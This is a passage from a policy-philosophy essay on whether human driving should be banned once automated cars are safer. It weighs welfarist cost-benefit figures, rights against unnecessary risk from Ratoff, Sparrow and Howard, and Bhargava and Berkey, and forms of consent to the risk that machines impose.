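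RAND's figures come from comparing two dates for allowing self-driving cars on the road, though they are often useful to people who want to ban human driving. Even in the scenario that saves more lives, other vehicles still account for 20% of miles after 40 years, and saving the 1.1 million lives doesn't depend on forcing anyone to switch.

### When safer cars mean more travel

Deaths depend on how far people travel as well as on how dangerous each mile is:

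*Deaths = deaths per mile × miles travelled*

If automated cars halve the risk of death per mile and total travel then rises by 30%, deaths fall to 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 of their old level, a reduction of 35%. From a baseline of 36,640 deaths in 2025, that would save about 12,800 lives a year, compared with 18,300 if travel stayed the same.

The 30% is only an illustration, but an increase is likely. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, expect personally owned automated cars to increase the total distance driven. Sitting in traffic is less of a burden for people who can work or sleep in the car, and people without licences would start making journeys of their own. Parking could increase or reduce the total. The Academies cite an estimate that American drivers spend an average of 17 hours a year looking for a space. An automated car could avoid that driving by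 going straight to an empty space, or add to it if the nearest cheap space is far away.

Extra travel can cancel a small safety advantage. If the cars lower the risk per mile by a fraction *s*, deaths stay the same when travel grows by 1/(1 − *s*) − 1. When *s* is one half, travel would have to double to cancel the gain. When *s* is 10%, the threshold in RAND's early scenario, an increase of about 11% is enough, and an increase of 30% would raise deaths by 17%. Kalra and Groves considered this problem, since RAND's model includes the cars' effect on demand for travel. Still, the argument from a marginal advantage depends on the cars reducing total deaths, and a lower risk per mile does not guarantee that.

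But a welfarist would weigh the additional deaths against the benefits people get from the additional journeys. The American government has a standard way to compare the two. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. Such a value describes what people will pay to reduce small risks, according to guidance for economists at the U.S. Coast Guard. It is not the price of any particular person. A value of $14.2 million means that the average person would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death.

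In the example, the extra travel causes about 5,500 deaths a year. At $14.2 million per death, the loss is $78 billion, or about 8 cents for each of the roughly one trillion extra miles. A man who cannot drive and wants to visit his daughter would surely value the trip at more than that. A car circling empty to avoid a parking charge might provide less than 8 cents of benefit per mile, and it would also add to congestion.

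### What driving would have to be worth

We can use the same value of life to estimate how much people would have to enjoy driving for a ban to be a mistake. Suppose a ban would halve road deaths from their 2025 level without changing the amount of travel. It would save 18,320 lives a year, worth about $260 billion. The Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026) reports 240 million licensed drivers, so the benefit is about $1,080 per driver per year. The average driver covers 13,735 miles a year, so this is again about 8 cents a mile, or $3 a day.

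If drivers would pay more than $1,080 a year on average to keep driving, and nothing else were at stake, the ban's losses would exceed its gains. Other costs of a ban lower that threshold. For example, if an automated car cost $10,000 more than an ordinary one and lasted 12 years, the extra cost would be more than $800 a year before interest, reducing the threshold for lost enjoyment to under $300.

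Counting injuries moves the figure in the other direction. Blincoe, Wang and colleagues calculated that American crashes in 2019 killed 36,500 people, injured 4.5 million and damaged 23 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019* reports that the harm came to nearly $1.4 trillion, including lost quality of life. Half of that is about $2,900 per driver. The table shows how the amount changes with the safety gain. Its last column uses the 2019 total, which includes deaths, so it replaces the column before it and should not be added to it.

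| Reduction in crash harm | Lives saved per year | Value per driver, deaths only | Value per driver, all crash harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 370 | $20 | $60 |
| 10% | about 3,700 | $220 | $580 |
| 50% | about 18,300 | $1,080 | $2,900 |
| 90% | about 33,000 | $1,950 | $5,250 |

Eidenmüller claims that the utilitarian calculation is indeterminate because nobody can easily quantify the joy of driving. Judging by the table, he seems right about marginal advantages. Many people would presumably pay more than $60 a year to keep driving, so a 1% advantage doesn't justify a ban even on welfarist terms. At 90%, a ban would reduce welfare only if the average driver valued driving at over $5,000 a year more than whatever else she could do in the car. Some enthusiasts would, but the average commuter probably wouldn't. We don't need an exact value for enjoyment when any plausible value gives the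 same answer. Eidenmüller concedes that converting benefits and costs into money makes the calculation more workable, but in a summary of his later essay for the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) he maintained that the welfarist view "assumes more than the welfarist calculus can yield".

In the middle of the table, the result depends heavily on whose enjoyment we measure. Suppose four-fifths of drivers have already switched by choice. A ban would then save about a fifth as many lives and bind a fifth as many people, so the benefit per remaining driver would be about the same as before. But the remaining drivers would be those who most wanted to keep driving, so an average over all 240 million drivers would understate their loss. On the other hand, if some of them keep driving because they like to go fast, they may be more dangerous than the average driver. Dorf also notes that automated cars can coordinate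 only with one another. The last human drivers might therefore do more damage per mile than the first ones to switch.

People may also value something about driving that they could not get elsewhere. If they value only the thrill, a racetrack, a go-kart or a simulator would replace much of it, and the loss from banning human driving on public roads would be small. In *A Future without Human Driving*, Seidman and Gaon (2020) describe driving on public roads as one of the most widely shared human experiences, in which strangers of every temperament have to accommodate one another. They quote a Dutch psychologist, D. J. van Lennep, who wrote in 1969, "I drive exactly the way I am." A racetrack would preserve very little of what they describe. Even so, both dislike city driving and favour a gradual move toward a ban, and they admit that other people are much of what makes driving dangerous and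 irritating.

Fear is easier to overestimate than enjoyment because experience can change it. Seidman and Gaon cite a late-2010s survey by the motoring organisation AAA in which 71% of Americans were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. Hardly anyone had tried one at the time. A legislature that assumed the same level of fear in every future year would probably exaggerate the loss of welfare from a ban.

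Enjoyment can change too. Eidenmüller suspects that driving becomes less pleasant when driverless cars surround you, and this gives him a better argument than the claim that joy is hard to measure. If he is right, admitting the cars reduces the value of driving, and drivers surveyed afterwards will have little enjoyment left to lose. A careful welfarist would count the loss from when the cars are admitted, while drivers still enjoy driving.

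The result of such a survey also depends on whether it asks drivers what they would pay to keep driving or what they would accept to stop, because people often demand more money to give something up than they would pay to keep it. A driver might pay $800 a year to keep driving but refuse to stop for less than $3,000. If a ban brings benefits of $1,080 per driver, it passes on the first figure and fails on the second. Adding up costs and benefits cannot tell us which figure to use, because that depends on whether drivers have a right to drive unless somebody buys them out, or other people have a right to safer roads unless drivers pay.

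How serious it is to take away the enjoyment of making decisions depends on the task. It is a serious objection to banning human driving, because many people enjoy driving for its own sake. A judge may also find bail decisions satisfying, but that satisfaction wouldn't justify keeping an innocent person in jail.

### Who gains, who pays and who loses work

A policy can increase total welfare even if the people it burdens get nothing from it. People who cannot drive would gain the most mobility from automated cars. About 35 million of the 275 million Americans aged 16 or over counted by the FHWA have no licence. Many of them are old, and most of the old ones are women. About 28% of women aged 80 or over have no licence, compared with roughly 8% of men. The *Innovation Highway Report* from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, estimates that moderately capable automated cars would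 let older people travel an extra 2.5 billion miles a year if they made up a quarter of all vehicles. It also estimates that only the most advanced cars would greatly help people with disabilities, so counting disabled people's mobility as a benefit assumes a more capable car than one that is merely safer than a human driver. These gains would come mostly from permitting automated cars. Banning human driving would add to them only if, for example, larger production made the cars cheaper.

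The savings from fewer crashes would spread widely. According to NHTSA, people not directly involved in a crash bear about three-quarters of the economic cost of crashes, mainly through insurance premiums, taxes and time lost in traffic. Taxpayers alone paid $30 billion in 2019, or about $230 per household. Someone who has never driven therefore already helps pay for other people's crashes, and would save some money if those people stopped driving.

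The losses from a ban on human driving would be more concentrated, falling on people whose old cars still work and people who drive for a living. The wages a taxi company saves are not themselves a net gain or loss, because passengers or shareholders gain what drivers lose. The net loss comes from drivers' months without work, lower pay in their next jobs and skills no longer in demand, and the net gain is any useful work they do instead. Much of this would happen without a ban, since companies would replace drivers wherever machines were cheaper. But a ban would also remove drivers who could have competed, such as a taxi driver whose regular customers prefer him.

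Welfarists have several replies to the charge that they ignore who loses, and one is compensation. Under economists' Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. Hypothetical compensation does little for a 55-year-old truck driver who loses his job, but a legislature could actually pay him, or buy back old cars. A ban on human driving that produced hundreds of billions of dollars in benefits would leave plenty of money for this. If the benefits were too small to compensate the losers fully, that would suggest the ban was not worth its cost.

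Another reply is to give more weight to gains and losses for people who have less, because an extra $1,000 usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A simple version multiplies each person's gain or loss by the average income divided by that person's income. Suppose a ban is worth $1,500 to someone who earns $160,000 and costs $1,000 to someone who earns $40,000, and the average income is $80,000. Without weights, the ban has a net gain of $500. With weights of one half and two, the gain counts as $750 and the loss as $2,000, so the ban has a net loss of $1,250.

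Weights can also help the case for a ban. A rich enthusiast may be willing to pay $10,000 a year to keep driving, partly because $10,000 means little to him, and without weights his pleasure would offset much of the danger to others. If people walking beside busy roads are poorer than the drivers, weighting makes the danger count for more. Some welfarists would go beyond income and give extra weight to anyone whose life is going badly. An 80-year-old who can't leave home without asking for a lift would then have a stronger claim on transport policy than a commuter who wants to read the news on the way to work.

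Choosing the weights is a moral judgment, and people who accept every crash statistic can still disagree about which weights to use. Leaving the weights out is also a moral judgment, because it treats a dollar as equally important to everyone. The Coast Guard's guidance warns economists against judging whether a regulation is justified solely by the total of its costs and benefits.

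## Weighing the right to drive against the right to safety

Whether drivers should be paid to stop driving, or should pay for the danger they cause, depends on what rights they and other people have. Philosophers who debate this mostly agree that automated cars will be safer, but they disagree about whether a person who drives anyway wrongs anyone.

### Human drivers as drunk robots

Sparrow and Howard argue against human driving in five steps:

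1. People arguably have a right to risk their own lives.
2. They have a much weaker right to impose risks on others who have not agreed to them.
3. The public accepts the danger of driving because transport and convenience require it, and resents any danger beyond that.
4. Once automated cars endanger third parties less than human drivers do, we no longer need human drivers for transport and convenience.
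5. A person who takes the wheel then imposes a needless risk and becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", so driving should be illegal.

The right to risk one's own life does little to justify a right to drive, as Dorf explains in his column for Justia Verdict (2016). A motorcyclist who refuses to wear a helmet can at least argue that the risk is his own, although his death might orphan his children and cost the state money. A driver can't make that argument, because his car can kill people outside it.

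Sparrow and Howard are tempted to say that nobody has a right to endanger others without their consent, but they hold back because every driver already does so and governments set speed limits higher than they would if only safety mattered. Their argument therefore depends on the third step, which separates the risks we tolerate from those we resent. As evidence, they cite strong public support for laws against drunk driving and growing support for laws against passive smoking.

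This is evidence about what people resent, which may differ from what they have a right to refuse. The public has never demanded speed limiters, although these would also save many lives. Sparrow and Howard reply that a limiter seems to make a car worse, whereas self-driving seems to make it better, so people will have less sympathy for someone who refuses to let the car drive. That may be a good prediction, but drivers' dislike of limiters doesn't reduce the harm to a pedestrian hit by a speeding car. If pedestrians have a right against needless risk, drivers who refuse limiters are already violating it.

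The fourth step also requires comparing the machine with each driver, not just with the average one. Sparrow and Howard note that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, so a machine could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. The comparison of human drivers to drunk robots doesn't fit a careful driver who is safer than the machine. Sparrow and Howard accept that someone who thinks in terms of duties to individuals might not want governments even to encourage automated cars until they are safer than most drivers, or perhaps than the best one.

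They give two replies. The first is that engineers will soon close the gap between the average driver and the best. Waymo's record supports this to some extent, since its injury crash rate would probably still be well below the rate for human drivers if we excluded drunk and distracted ones. The second is that governments should reason as utilitarians about public health, because waiting for a machine that beats the best driver would endanger many people to protect a few. But this is no longer an argument from rights, because it would justify stopping the careful woman from driving for other people's benefit, although she puts them at no more risk than the machine would.

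### Ratoff's defence of the driver

In 2022 the philosopher William Ratoff argued that a legal duty to use self-driving cars would be wrong even if they were safer, affordable and widely available. His argument has two premises:

1. The state may forbid an activity only if it violates the rights of third parties.
2. People who drive themselves on public roads, when they could use a self-driving car, do not violate the rights of third parties.

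It follows that the state may not make people use self-driving cars.

The first premise is a version of the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* in 1859. Mill held that society may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others. Ratoff follows the philosophers who take "harm" to mean a violation of rights. If harm meant any loss of wellbeing, the state could refuse a divorce because it would make the other spouse miserable, or punish attempted suicide because of the distress to the person's family.

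On this reading, we can conclude very little from the harm principle until we know what rights people have. Critics have said that the principle is therefore useless, since a theory of rights would settle on its own what the state may forbid. Ratoff replies that this doesn't affect his argument, because everyone who accepts the principle agrees that the state may not ban conduct that violates no rights. He is right, but his argument then depends almost entirely on its second premise. A liberal who thinks people have a right to protection from avoidable danger can accept the harm principle and still support a ban on human driving.

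Ratoff begins his defence of the second premise by putting the burden of proof on the other side. We can easily name the right that someone violates by killing, kidnapping or punching another person, but it is much harder to name one that an ordinary driver violates by driving to work. He thinks the best candidate is a right not to be subject to unnecessary risks, which he finds in Sparrow and Howard's argument.

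He defines an activity as posing an unnecessary risk if some other activity has the same benefits without that risk. By this definition, he concedes, human driving will pose an unnecessary risk to third parties once people can get the same transport and convenience from a safer machine. He also accepts that a right against unnecessary risk explains why the state may ban drunk driving and require indicator lights.

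Ratoff objects that the right cannot cover every unnecessary risk. Someone who jogs on the pavement when he has a treadmill at home slightly raises the chance of knocking over and seriously injuring a stranger, but hardly anyone thinks he violates the stranger's rights. Ratoff concludes that people have a right only against *significant* unnecessary risks, meaning risks above some threshold.

To show that ordinary driving falls below the threshold, he compares it with a drive taken purely for pleasure. Let *X* be the risk that a human driver imposes on others during a trip, and *Y* the smaller risk from a self-driving car making the same trip. Someone who goes for a pleasure drive instead of staying at home, where they would endanger nobody, adds a risk of *X*. Someone who has to make the trip anyway, and drives instead of letting the machine do it, adds only *X* − *Y*, which is less than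 *X* because *Y* is greater than zero. So if the pleasure drive doesn't violate anyone's rights, neither does driving to work.

Ratoff thinks it is obvious that the pleasure drive violates nobody's rights, because the chance of killing anyone is tiny. The American totals he cites for 2014, 32,675 deaths in 3,026 billion miles, come to one death per 93 million miles, not the one per 1.08 million he states, so the risk is far smaller than he says. At that rate, a ten-mile drive has about a 1 in 9 million chance of killing someone, including the driver.

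Bhargava and Berkey would reject the claim that pleasure drives are innocent, because they think driving on public roads merely for fun is often already wrong and most people don't take the danger to others seriously enough. Anyone who agrees with them can accept all of Ratoff's arithmetic and still reject his conclusion.

Ratoff's definition of unnecessary risk also weakens the comparison. Watching television doesn't have the same benefits as a drive along the coast, at least for someone who loves driving. If we count the particular pleasure of driving as a benefit, the coastal drive isn't an unnecessary risk, so we can't use its innocence to judge a bored commuter who could have let the machine drive. If we treat all pleasures as interchangeable, the comparison works, but then people who lose the pleasure of driving have little to complain about, because they can watch television instead.

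### Ratio or difference

Suppose the risk per mile is 1 for a sober human driver, 0.2 for an automated car and 4 for a drunk driver. We can compare each choice with its safer alternative by dividing one risk by the other or by subtracting.

| Choice | Risk | Risk of the alternative | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving sober instead of using the machine | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Driving drunk instead of sober | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
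| Driving for pleasure instead of staying at home | 1 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Jogging outside instead of on a treadmill | tiny | 0 | infinite | tiny |

The figure for the machine is realistic. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes corresponds to 0.18, and the 68% reduction that IIHS found in police-reportable crashes corresponds to 0.32, although both comparisons include drunk drivers in the human average. The figure for drunk drivers is probably too low. Ratoff cites 10,497 deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2016, which were 28% of all American road deaths. If drunk drivers cover a fraction *f* of all miles, their risk relative to everyone else's is

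(0.28 / *f*) ÷ (0.72 / (1 − *f*))

This equals 4 only if drunk drivers cover about 9% of all miles. If they cover 2%, it is about 19. Many of the dead were the drunk drivers themselves, so the danger to third parties could be different.

A sober person who refuses the machine is slightly worse than a drunk driver is today if we compare the ratio of each one's risk to that of the safer option, but only about a quarter as bad if we compare the difference. The phrase "drunk robot" is persuasive if rights depend on the ratio. The Irish Examiner's *Self-driving cars raise issue of AI ethics as well as road safety* also uses a relative test, suggesting that the danger from human drivers could become unacceptable compared with the safer option, whereas Ratoff's threshold applies to the difference.

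The two measures also change differently as the machine improves. If its risk falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the ratio rises from 5 to 20, but the difference rises only from 0.8 to 0.95. The difference can never exceed 1, because the machine cannot remove more danger than the human driver creates. On Ratoff's view, then, ordinary driving would not violate rights even if the machines were perfect and every remaining road death happened because somebody had chosen to drive.

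Neither measure gives believable results on its own. The jogger's ratio is infinite, so anyone who relies only on ratios has to condemn him. Using only differences means deciding how long a trip to consider. A drunk driver who goes one mile adds 3 units of risk, while a sober driver who goes four miles instead of using the machine adds 3.2. If rights depended on the risk added per trip, the sober driver would be worse than the drunk one. Measuring the difference per mile avoids this result, but a pedestrian has no obvious reason to care about risk per mile rather than her total risk.

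Ratoff anticipates the objection that his argument would also rule out ordinary traffic laws. He answers that drunk driving, speeding and signalling by hand add much more risk than choosing to drive does. This is plausible for drunk driving and for his example of speeding, driving at 150 miles per hour, but much less plausible for signalling by hand. He holds that a pleasure drive, which adds 1 unit of risk per mile, stays below the threshold. A driver on her way to work who signals by hand would therefore cross it only if she more than doubled her risk to others, and Ratoff gives no evidence that she does. The same problem arises for someone who drives at 30 miles per hour where the limit is 25. So he probably has to give up some traffic laws he wants to keep, or justify them in some other way.

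A right that depends on both the size of a risk and the burden of avoiding it would fit these cases better. Signalling by hand may add far less danger than driving drunk, but using a light instead is almost no burden to the driver. The jogger adds hardly any danger, and using a treadmill would deprive him of fresh air. On this view, the case against human driving gets stronger as automated cars become cheaper and more convenient, even if they become no safer.

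### Tiny risks from millions of drivers

A single drive is very unlikely to kill anyone, but people drive for decades. The average American now drives 13,735 miles a year. At the 2014 rate, and if we assign each death to one driver, someone who drives that much has about a 1 in 6,700 chance each year of being at the wheel when someone dies. Over fifty years, the chance is about 1 in 135. Someone who thinks a 1 in 9 million chance is obviously trivial may be less sure about 1 in 135.

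The risk also looks larger to the people exposed to it. Ratoff mentions that 32,675 of the 2,626,418 deaths in the United States in 2014 happened on the roads. That is about one death in 80. A pedestrian faces danger from every driver who passes her, so her total risk can be serious even when no single driver adds significantly to it.

A rights theory can take this total into account without becoming an aggregate welfare argument, because it can add up the risks one person faces without adding up the claims of different people. A welfarist adds up deaths across the population. If machines had prevented four-fifths of the road deaths in 2014, they would have saved about 26,000 lives that year, and a welfarist would count this as a reason to use them. A rights theorist can look instead at what the change would do for each person. If road crashes caused roughly one death in 400 instead of one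 in 80, each person would be safer, and she could demand that safety for her own sake.

It is harder to say who violates her right. If each driver adds an insignificant risk, her safety would barely change if any one of them stopped. The "activity" in Ratoff's first premise could mean either one person's driving or human driving as a whole. If it means one person's driving, there may be no violation for the state to prevent. If it means human driving as a whole, the activity imposes a large and avoidable risk on her, and a legislature can regulate it much as it regulates pollution. The state can require cleaner engines without showing that one car's exhaust made someone ill.

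Müller and Gogoll, in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, compare the risks of driving with those of burning fuel. They note that we can usually tell who was responsible when one driver injures another, whereas the causes of harm from pollution are much more complex. A driver who never hits anyone can therefore say that those who cause crashes should be the ones to answer for them, but this doesn't help a pedestrian, who can't tell beforehand which driver will hit her.

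Müller and Gogoll also use a thought experiment about a hand grenade, adapted from the philosopher Jason Brennan, to argue that traffic risk is not negligible and that people do not accept such risks without some compensation. We can test the first claim with a simpler example. If someone enjoyed pressing a button that had a 1 in 9 million chance of killing a stranger, most of us would probably tell him to stop, although the chance is about the same on a ten-mile drive. If so, we tolerate driving for some reason other than its tiny risk, perhaps because we need transport or because each of us imposes similar risks on the others.

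### From a duty to a ban

Bhargava and Berkey start from drunk driving, which nearly everyone thinks is wrong even when staying sober is inconvenient. They say the best explanation is a stricter version of their principle about choosing the safer of two comparable means. The stricter version applies even if the safer means is modestly more burdensome. They think an extra risk of as little as 5% or 10% is significant when people impose it on large populations.

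They compare what each duty requires the driver to give up, and do not claim that machines improve on sober drivers by as much as sober drivers improve on drunk ones. Someone who has been drinking may have to find another driver or wait for hours before going home. Someone who uses an automated car that meets their conditions on cost and reliability can still leave when she wants and travel just as fast. So they conclude that a duty to use the machine should be less controversial than the duty not to drive drunk.

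This principle has two advantages over a general ban on unnecessary risk. People can keep their goals and need only pursue them by safer means, so nobody has to stop visiting friends because the journey is dangerous. The principle also takes into account what the safer means would cost each person. An extra five dollars might be modest for a long road trip but too much for a trip to the nearest supermarket.

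The principle has consequences for drivers now. Bhargava and Berkey say that it condemns someone who drives a Hummer through streets full of pedestrians, with hardly any other vehicles around, when a smaller car would do just as well, because preferring the Hummer is not a good enough excuse. They say it doesn't condemn large SUVs in general, because these can carry and tow more than small cars and protect their own occupants better.

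Ratoff's jogger shows where the principle needs more detail. If running outside and on a treadmill are equally effective exercise, the jogger uses the riskier means, and he would fail a test based on a 5% or 10% increase in risk. Bhargava and Berkey could answer that fresh air is part of what he wants, or that his risk is too small in absolute terms. Both answers are reasonable, but a driver could similarly say that steering is part of what he wants, or that his own trip is unlikely to hurt anybody.

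Even if people have a duty to use self-driving cars, it doesn't follow that the state may ban human driving. Ratoff allows that people might be morally obliged to use self-driving cars and denies only that the state may force them to. North Dakota University System's essay on the duty is more sceptical, and argues that limiting people's freedom to choose requires extraordinary evidence. It finds the case for a duty strongest for people whose driving is unusually dangerous, such as drunk drivers and people with certain medical conditions. A legislature that followed this reasoning could bar dangerous drivers from driving and let everyone else continue.

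Bhargava and Berkey defend a ban on new ordinary cars by comparing it with compulsory vaccination. An unvaccinated person can infect others, and high vaccination rates protect even people who can't have the vaccine. Similarly, they argue, automated cars protect people better when there are more of them. They quote estimates from a European Commission report that automated cars would save 1,100 American lives a year at 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. On these estimates, each additional ten percentage points would save about 2,100 more lives a year between 10% and 50%, and about 3,000 more between 50% and 90%.

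Those estimates are from 2018 or earlier, and Waymo's record since then makes the comparison with vaccination look weaker. Its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers even though people were still driving nearly all the vehicles around them, so much of the benefit evidently doesn't require almost everyone to switch. The cars are useful immediately, which strengthens the case for allowing them and weakens the argument that voluntary switching would achieve little. Bhargava and Berkey do recognise that each person who switches protects the people she meets on the road, whatever everyone else does.

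They also think that a ban is easier to justify than compulsory vaccination because it doesn't require injecting anyone, which is a real difference. They add that automated cars only reduce risks that drivers already face, whereas a vaccine adds a small new one. This is less convincing, because a ban would also expose drivers to a new risk, that of a fleet-wide software failure.

Ratoff would still object that this argument for a ban relies on the public good. Anyone who rejects his first premise, as Dorf in effect does, must hold that when enough is at stake, the state may restrict people who violate no rights. Ratoff replies that the world might be much better if the state confiscated and redistributed 99.9% of Jeff Bezos's wealth, but that Bezos's property rights clearly forbid it. He adds that if the state could coerce people merely to promote the good, it could imprison people who survive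 suicide attempts whenever prison kept them safer.

The suicide example doesn't show as much as he needs. We can hold that the state must never coerce people for their own good but may restrict them to protect others, even when nobody's rights are at stake. The Bezos example is closer because it involves sacrificing one person for others. But taking nearly everything someone owns is far more severe than making them travel in a different kind of car. A person could condemn the confiscation and support the ban because they think the public good justifies small restrictions but not large ones. Whether the ban is a small restriction depends on what people lose when they can no longer drive.

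### What a right to drive would protect

If a right to drive protects movement, a ban might not violate the right of someone who could still reach the same places at the same times for the same price. But the right would protect people who couldn't, such as a farmer whose road self-driving cars aren't designed to handle or a nurse who can't afford the new car. Their objection to a ban would be much stronger than that of someone who simply prefers to drive.

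Control of a car matters partly because it lets people decide where and when to go. A passenger in an automated car can do this only as long as the company's software allows the journey, and under a ban on human driving she would have no car she could drive instead. A right to move freely would therefore require some protection against being denied journeys, though that protection need not include letting people drive themselves.

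Driving also gives people control over their own safety. Forcing a very careful driver to ride in a machine that drives worse than she does would put her in more danger for the sake of others, which is far more serious than depriving her of the pleasure of driving. A legislature that bans human driving for everyone would have to check that the machine is safer even for the best drivers, or accept that it is sacrificing some of their safety.

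The third kind of control is the activity of driving itself. Sparrow and Howard describe the car as an extension of the driver, through which she can exercise agency and express her personality. The North Dakota essay goes further and warns that letting machines take over our decisions may leave us less able to decide for ourselves. This seems exaggerated if we lose only decisions about steering and braking, since people who travel by train don't seem noticeably worse at running their lives. Still, driving requires judgment about other people. In a survey the essay cites, 91% of respondents said that consideration for other road users is as important as following the formal rules.

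*Driving Into the Future* predicts that driving will slowly die out and describes the satisfaction of controlling one's own destiny on the open highway as a value beyond transport. Bhargava and Berkey don't deny that people enjoy driving, but they consider the loss of this pleasure modest at most. They compare the pleasure of driving with that of drinking, which doesn't excuse driving home drunk, and point out that people could still drive on private roads or racetracks.

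Their comparison with drunk driving suggests that even intense enjoyment would not be enough. They count any setback to a person's interests as a cost, so an enthusiast could argue that his loss is much more than modest and that their principle therefore lets him drive. But we wouldn't accept this argument from a drinker, however much he loved driving drunk. If enjoyment can't justify endangering others in his case, it is hard to see why it would for the enthusiast, unless the enthusiast's danger is too small to violate anyone's rights. Whether it is too small depends on the earlier dispute about which risks count.

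Ratoff bases the right to drive on a natural right to do as one pleases, and to own and responsibly use things such as cars, as long as one respects the rights of others, rather than on movement, control or enjoyment. On this view the state needs a good reason to stop people driving, even if they have no good reason to drive. But owning a car doesn't obviously include a right to use it on public roads. The state already requires drivers to have licences, and a ban limited to public roads would let people keep their cars and drive them on private land. Ratoff could reply that the state controls nearly all the roads, so it can't set whatever terms it likes as a private owner could. It would have to give drivers a reason for the ban that they could not fairly dismiss, and a large reduction in danger to other people is at least a good candidate.

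A judge who loses the power to decide bail can't claim even this much. She holds that power for the sake of defendants and the public, and has no right to keep it if they would be better served without her. If rights prevent a legislature from handing bail decisions to a machine, they must be the defendant's rights.

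## Finding consent to the risk that machines impose

People can waive their rights. A boxer who agrees to a fight isn't wronged when his opponent hits him, although the same punches would wrong him in the street. If everyone near an automated car had agreed to the danger, a legislature could allow the cars on the road without deciding which risks violate rights.

A passenger in a driverless car agrees to the company's terms before she rides, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car has made no such agreement. Her city may have voted for the cars, or it may have objected and been overruled by the state. Anyone who argues that she has still consented must base that claim on her use of the road, on what she would say if asked, or on the votes of her representatives.

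### When everyone affected can say no

To actually consent, a person must understand roughly what she is agreeing to and be free to refuse. The passenger comes closest to giving such consent, and her agreement can justify the risk to her own body. But it may not be well informed. A Tesla robotaxi passenger, for example, has no published crash rate to consult. Her agreement would also mean much less if human driving were banned and accepting the company's terms were her only way to get to work.

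A passenger in a driverless car, however well informed, can't consent to its risks on behalf of people outside it. Mass Transit's *MN* reports that a resident at a hearing in Minneapolis argued that once a company has proved its cars no more dangerous than existing taxis, each customer should be free to choose whether to ride. That is a good reason to let willing passengers ride, but cyclists don't get to decide whether the service uses their street.

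Consent works much better when a decision binds only the people who agreed to it. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a private alternative to the courts, has offered an "AI arbitrator" since November 2025. It handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can settle from documents alone (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The software summarises each side's case, the parties correct the summaries, and the software then drafts a decision. A human arbitrator revises the draft if necessary and issues it. The parties can object to the human arbitrator assigned to them (National Law Review, *The AI Arbitrator Is Here*, 2026). Either party can also choose to have the case decided by ordinary arbitration instead.

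The American Arbitration Association reports that early tests of its AI arbitrator settled disputes 20–25% faster and at least 35% more cheaply, so both sides may have good reason to agree to use it. Because a person still issues every decision, they aren't agreeing to remove human judgment. But according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the software's draft, so they can't tell whether the human arbitrator rewrote it or merely signed it.

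The association also sells a simulator that predicts how a dispute might end. One party can use it without asking the other (American Arbitration Association, 2026), which is reasonable because the prediction binds nobody. The law firm Dechert expects the AI arbitrator itself to expand to other kinds of dispute during 2026. If large companies eventually wrote it into their standard contracts, a customer's agreement to it could mean as little as a passenger's agreement to terms she hasn't read.

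A court could similarly let a defendant choose whether a judge or a machine decides his bail. If refusing the machine didn't count against him, his agreement would answer any complaint he had about losing a human decision. But it wouldn't bind the people he might harm if the machine released him, and they have no practical way to give their own consent.

### Agreement by using the road

Tacit consent is agreement that people show through their actions rather than their words. John Locke claimed in 1689 that someone who merely travels freely on a country's highway thereby agrees to obey its government. By the same reasoning, a pedestrian who keeps walking through a city full of automated cars has accepted them.

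David Hume gave the standard reply in 1748, that we might as well say a man agrees to obey a ship's captain by staying on board, although he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Conduct shows agreement only if the person had a reasonable alternative. Someone who goes go-karting could easily have stayed away, so we can fairly say she accepts the ordinary bumps. But a pedestrian can avoid automated cars only by avoiding the streets where she lives and works.

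Human drivers never obtained pedestrians' agreement to the risk they impose. Someone who has crossed city streets for forty years was born into a world with traffic, much as Hume's passenger was carried aboard a ship asleep and woke at sea. She has at most accepted human drivers, the only ones there were, so opponents of automated cars could argue that the machines need a fresh agreement. But if the lack of consent were enough to keep automated cars off the road, it would be enough to remove human drivers too.

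### Better prospects for everyone

Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give if asked under suitable conditions. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient, but they can't when the patient is awake and refuses. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, because nobody has agreed to anything. Hypothetical consent can still help to justify a policy by showing that everyone has good reason to accept it. The justification then comes from those reasons rather than from any agreement, so we have to check that they apply to each person.

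Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) offer the best-developed reasons of this kind in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They start from an objection by the philosopher Patrick Lin. If automated cars cut American road deaths from 32,000 a year to 16,000, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Lin finds this trade-off troubling.

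A welfarist would subtract 4,000 from 20,000. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin refuse to, because they think a liberal state may not violate one person's fundamental rights for other people's benefit, however large the benefit. They argue that nobody is sacrificed if the cars lower everyone's risk. In their view, we should judge whether a policy is in someone's interest ex ante, by her prospects when the legislature decides, and not ex post, by what happens to her. Their example is a man who has to travel from Egypt to South Africa and has good evidence that flying is much safer than going by boat. Flying is the prudent choice even if his plane crashes and the boat arrives safely.

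They make the same point about windshields. A modern windshield, glued into its frame, makes cars safer overall, but it might delay a rescue by a few minutes, and somebody might bleed to death as a result. Fitting the windshield was still in that person's interest, because nobody could have known that she would be the exception.

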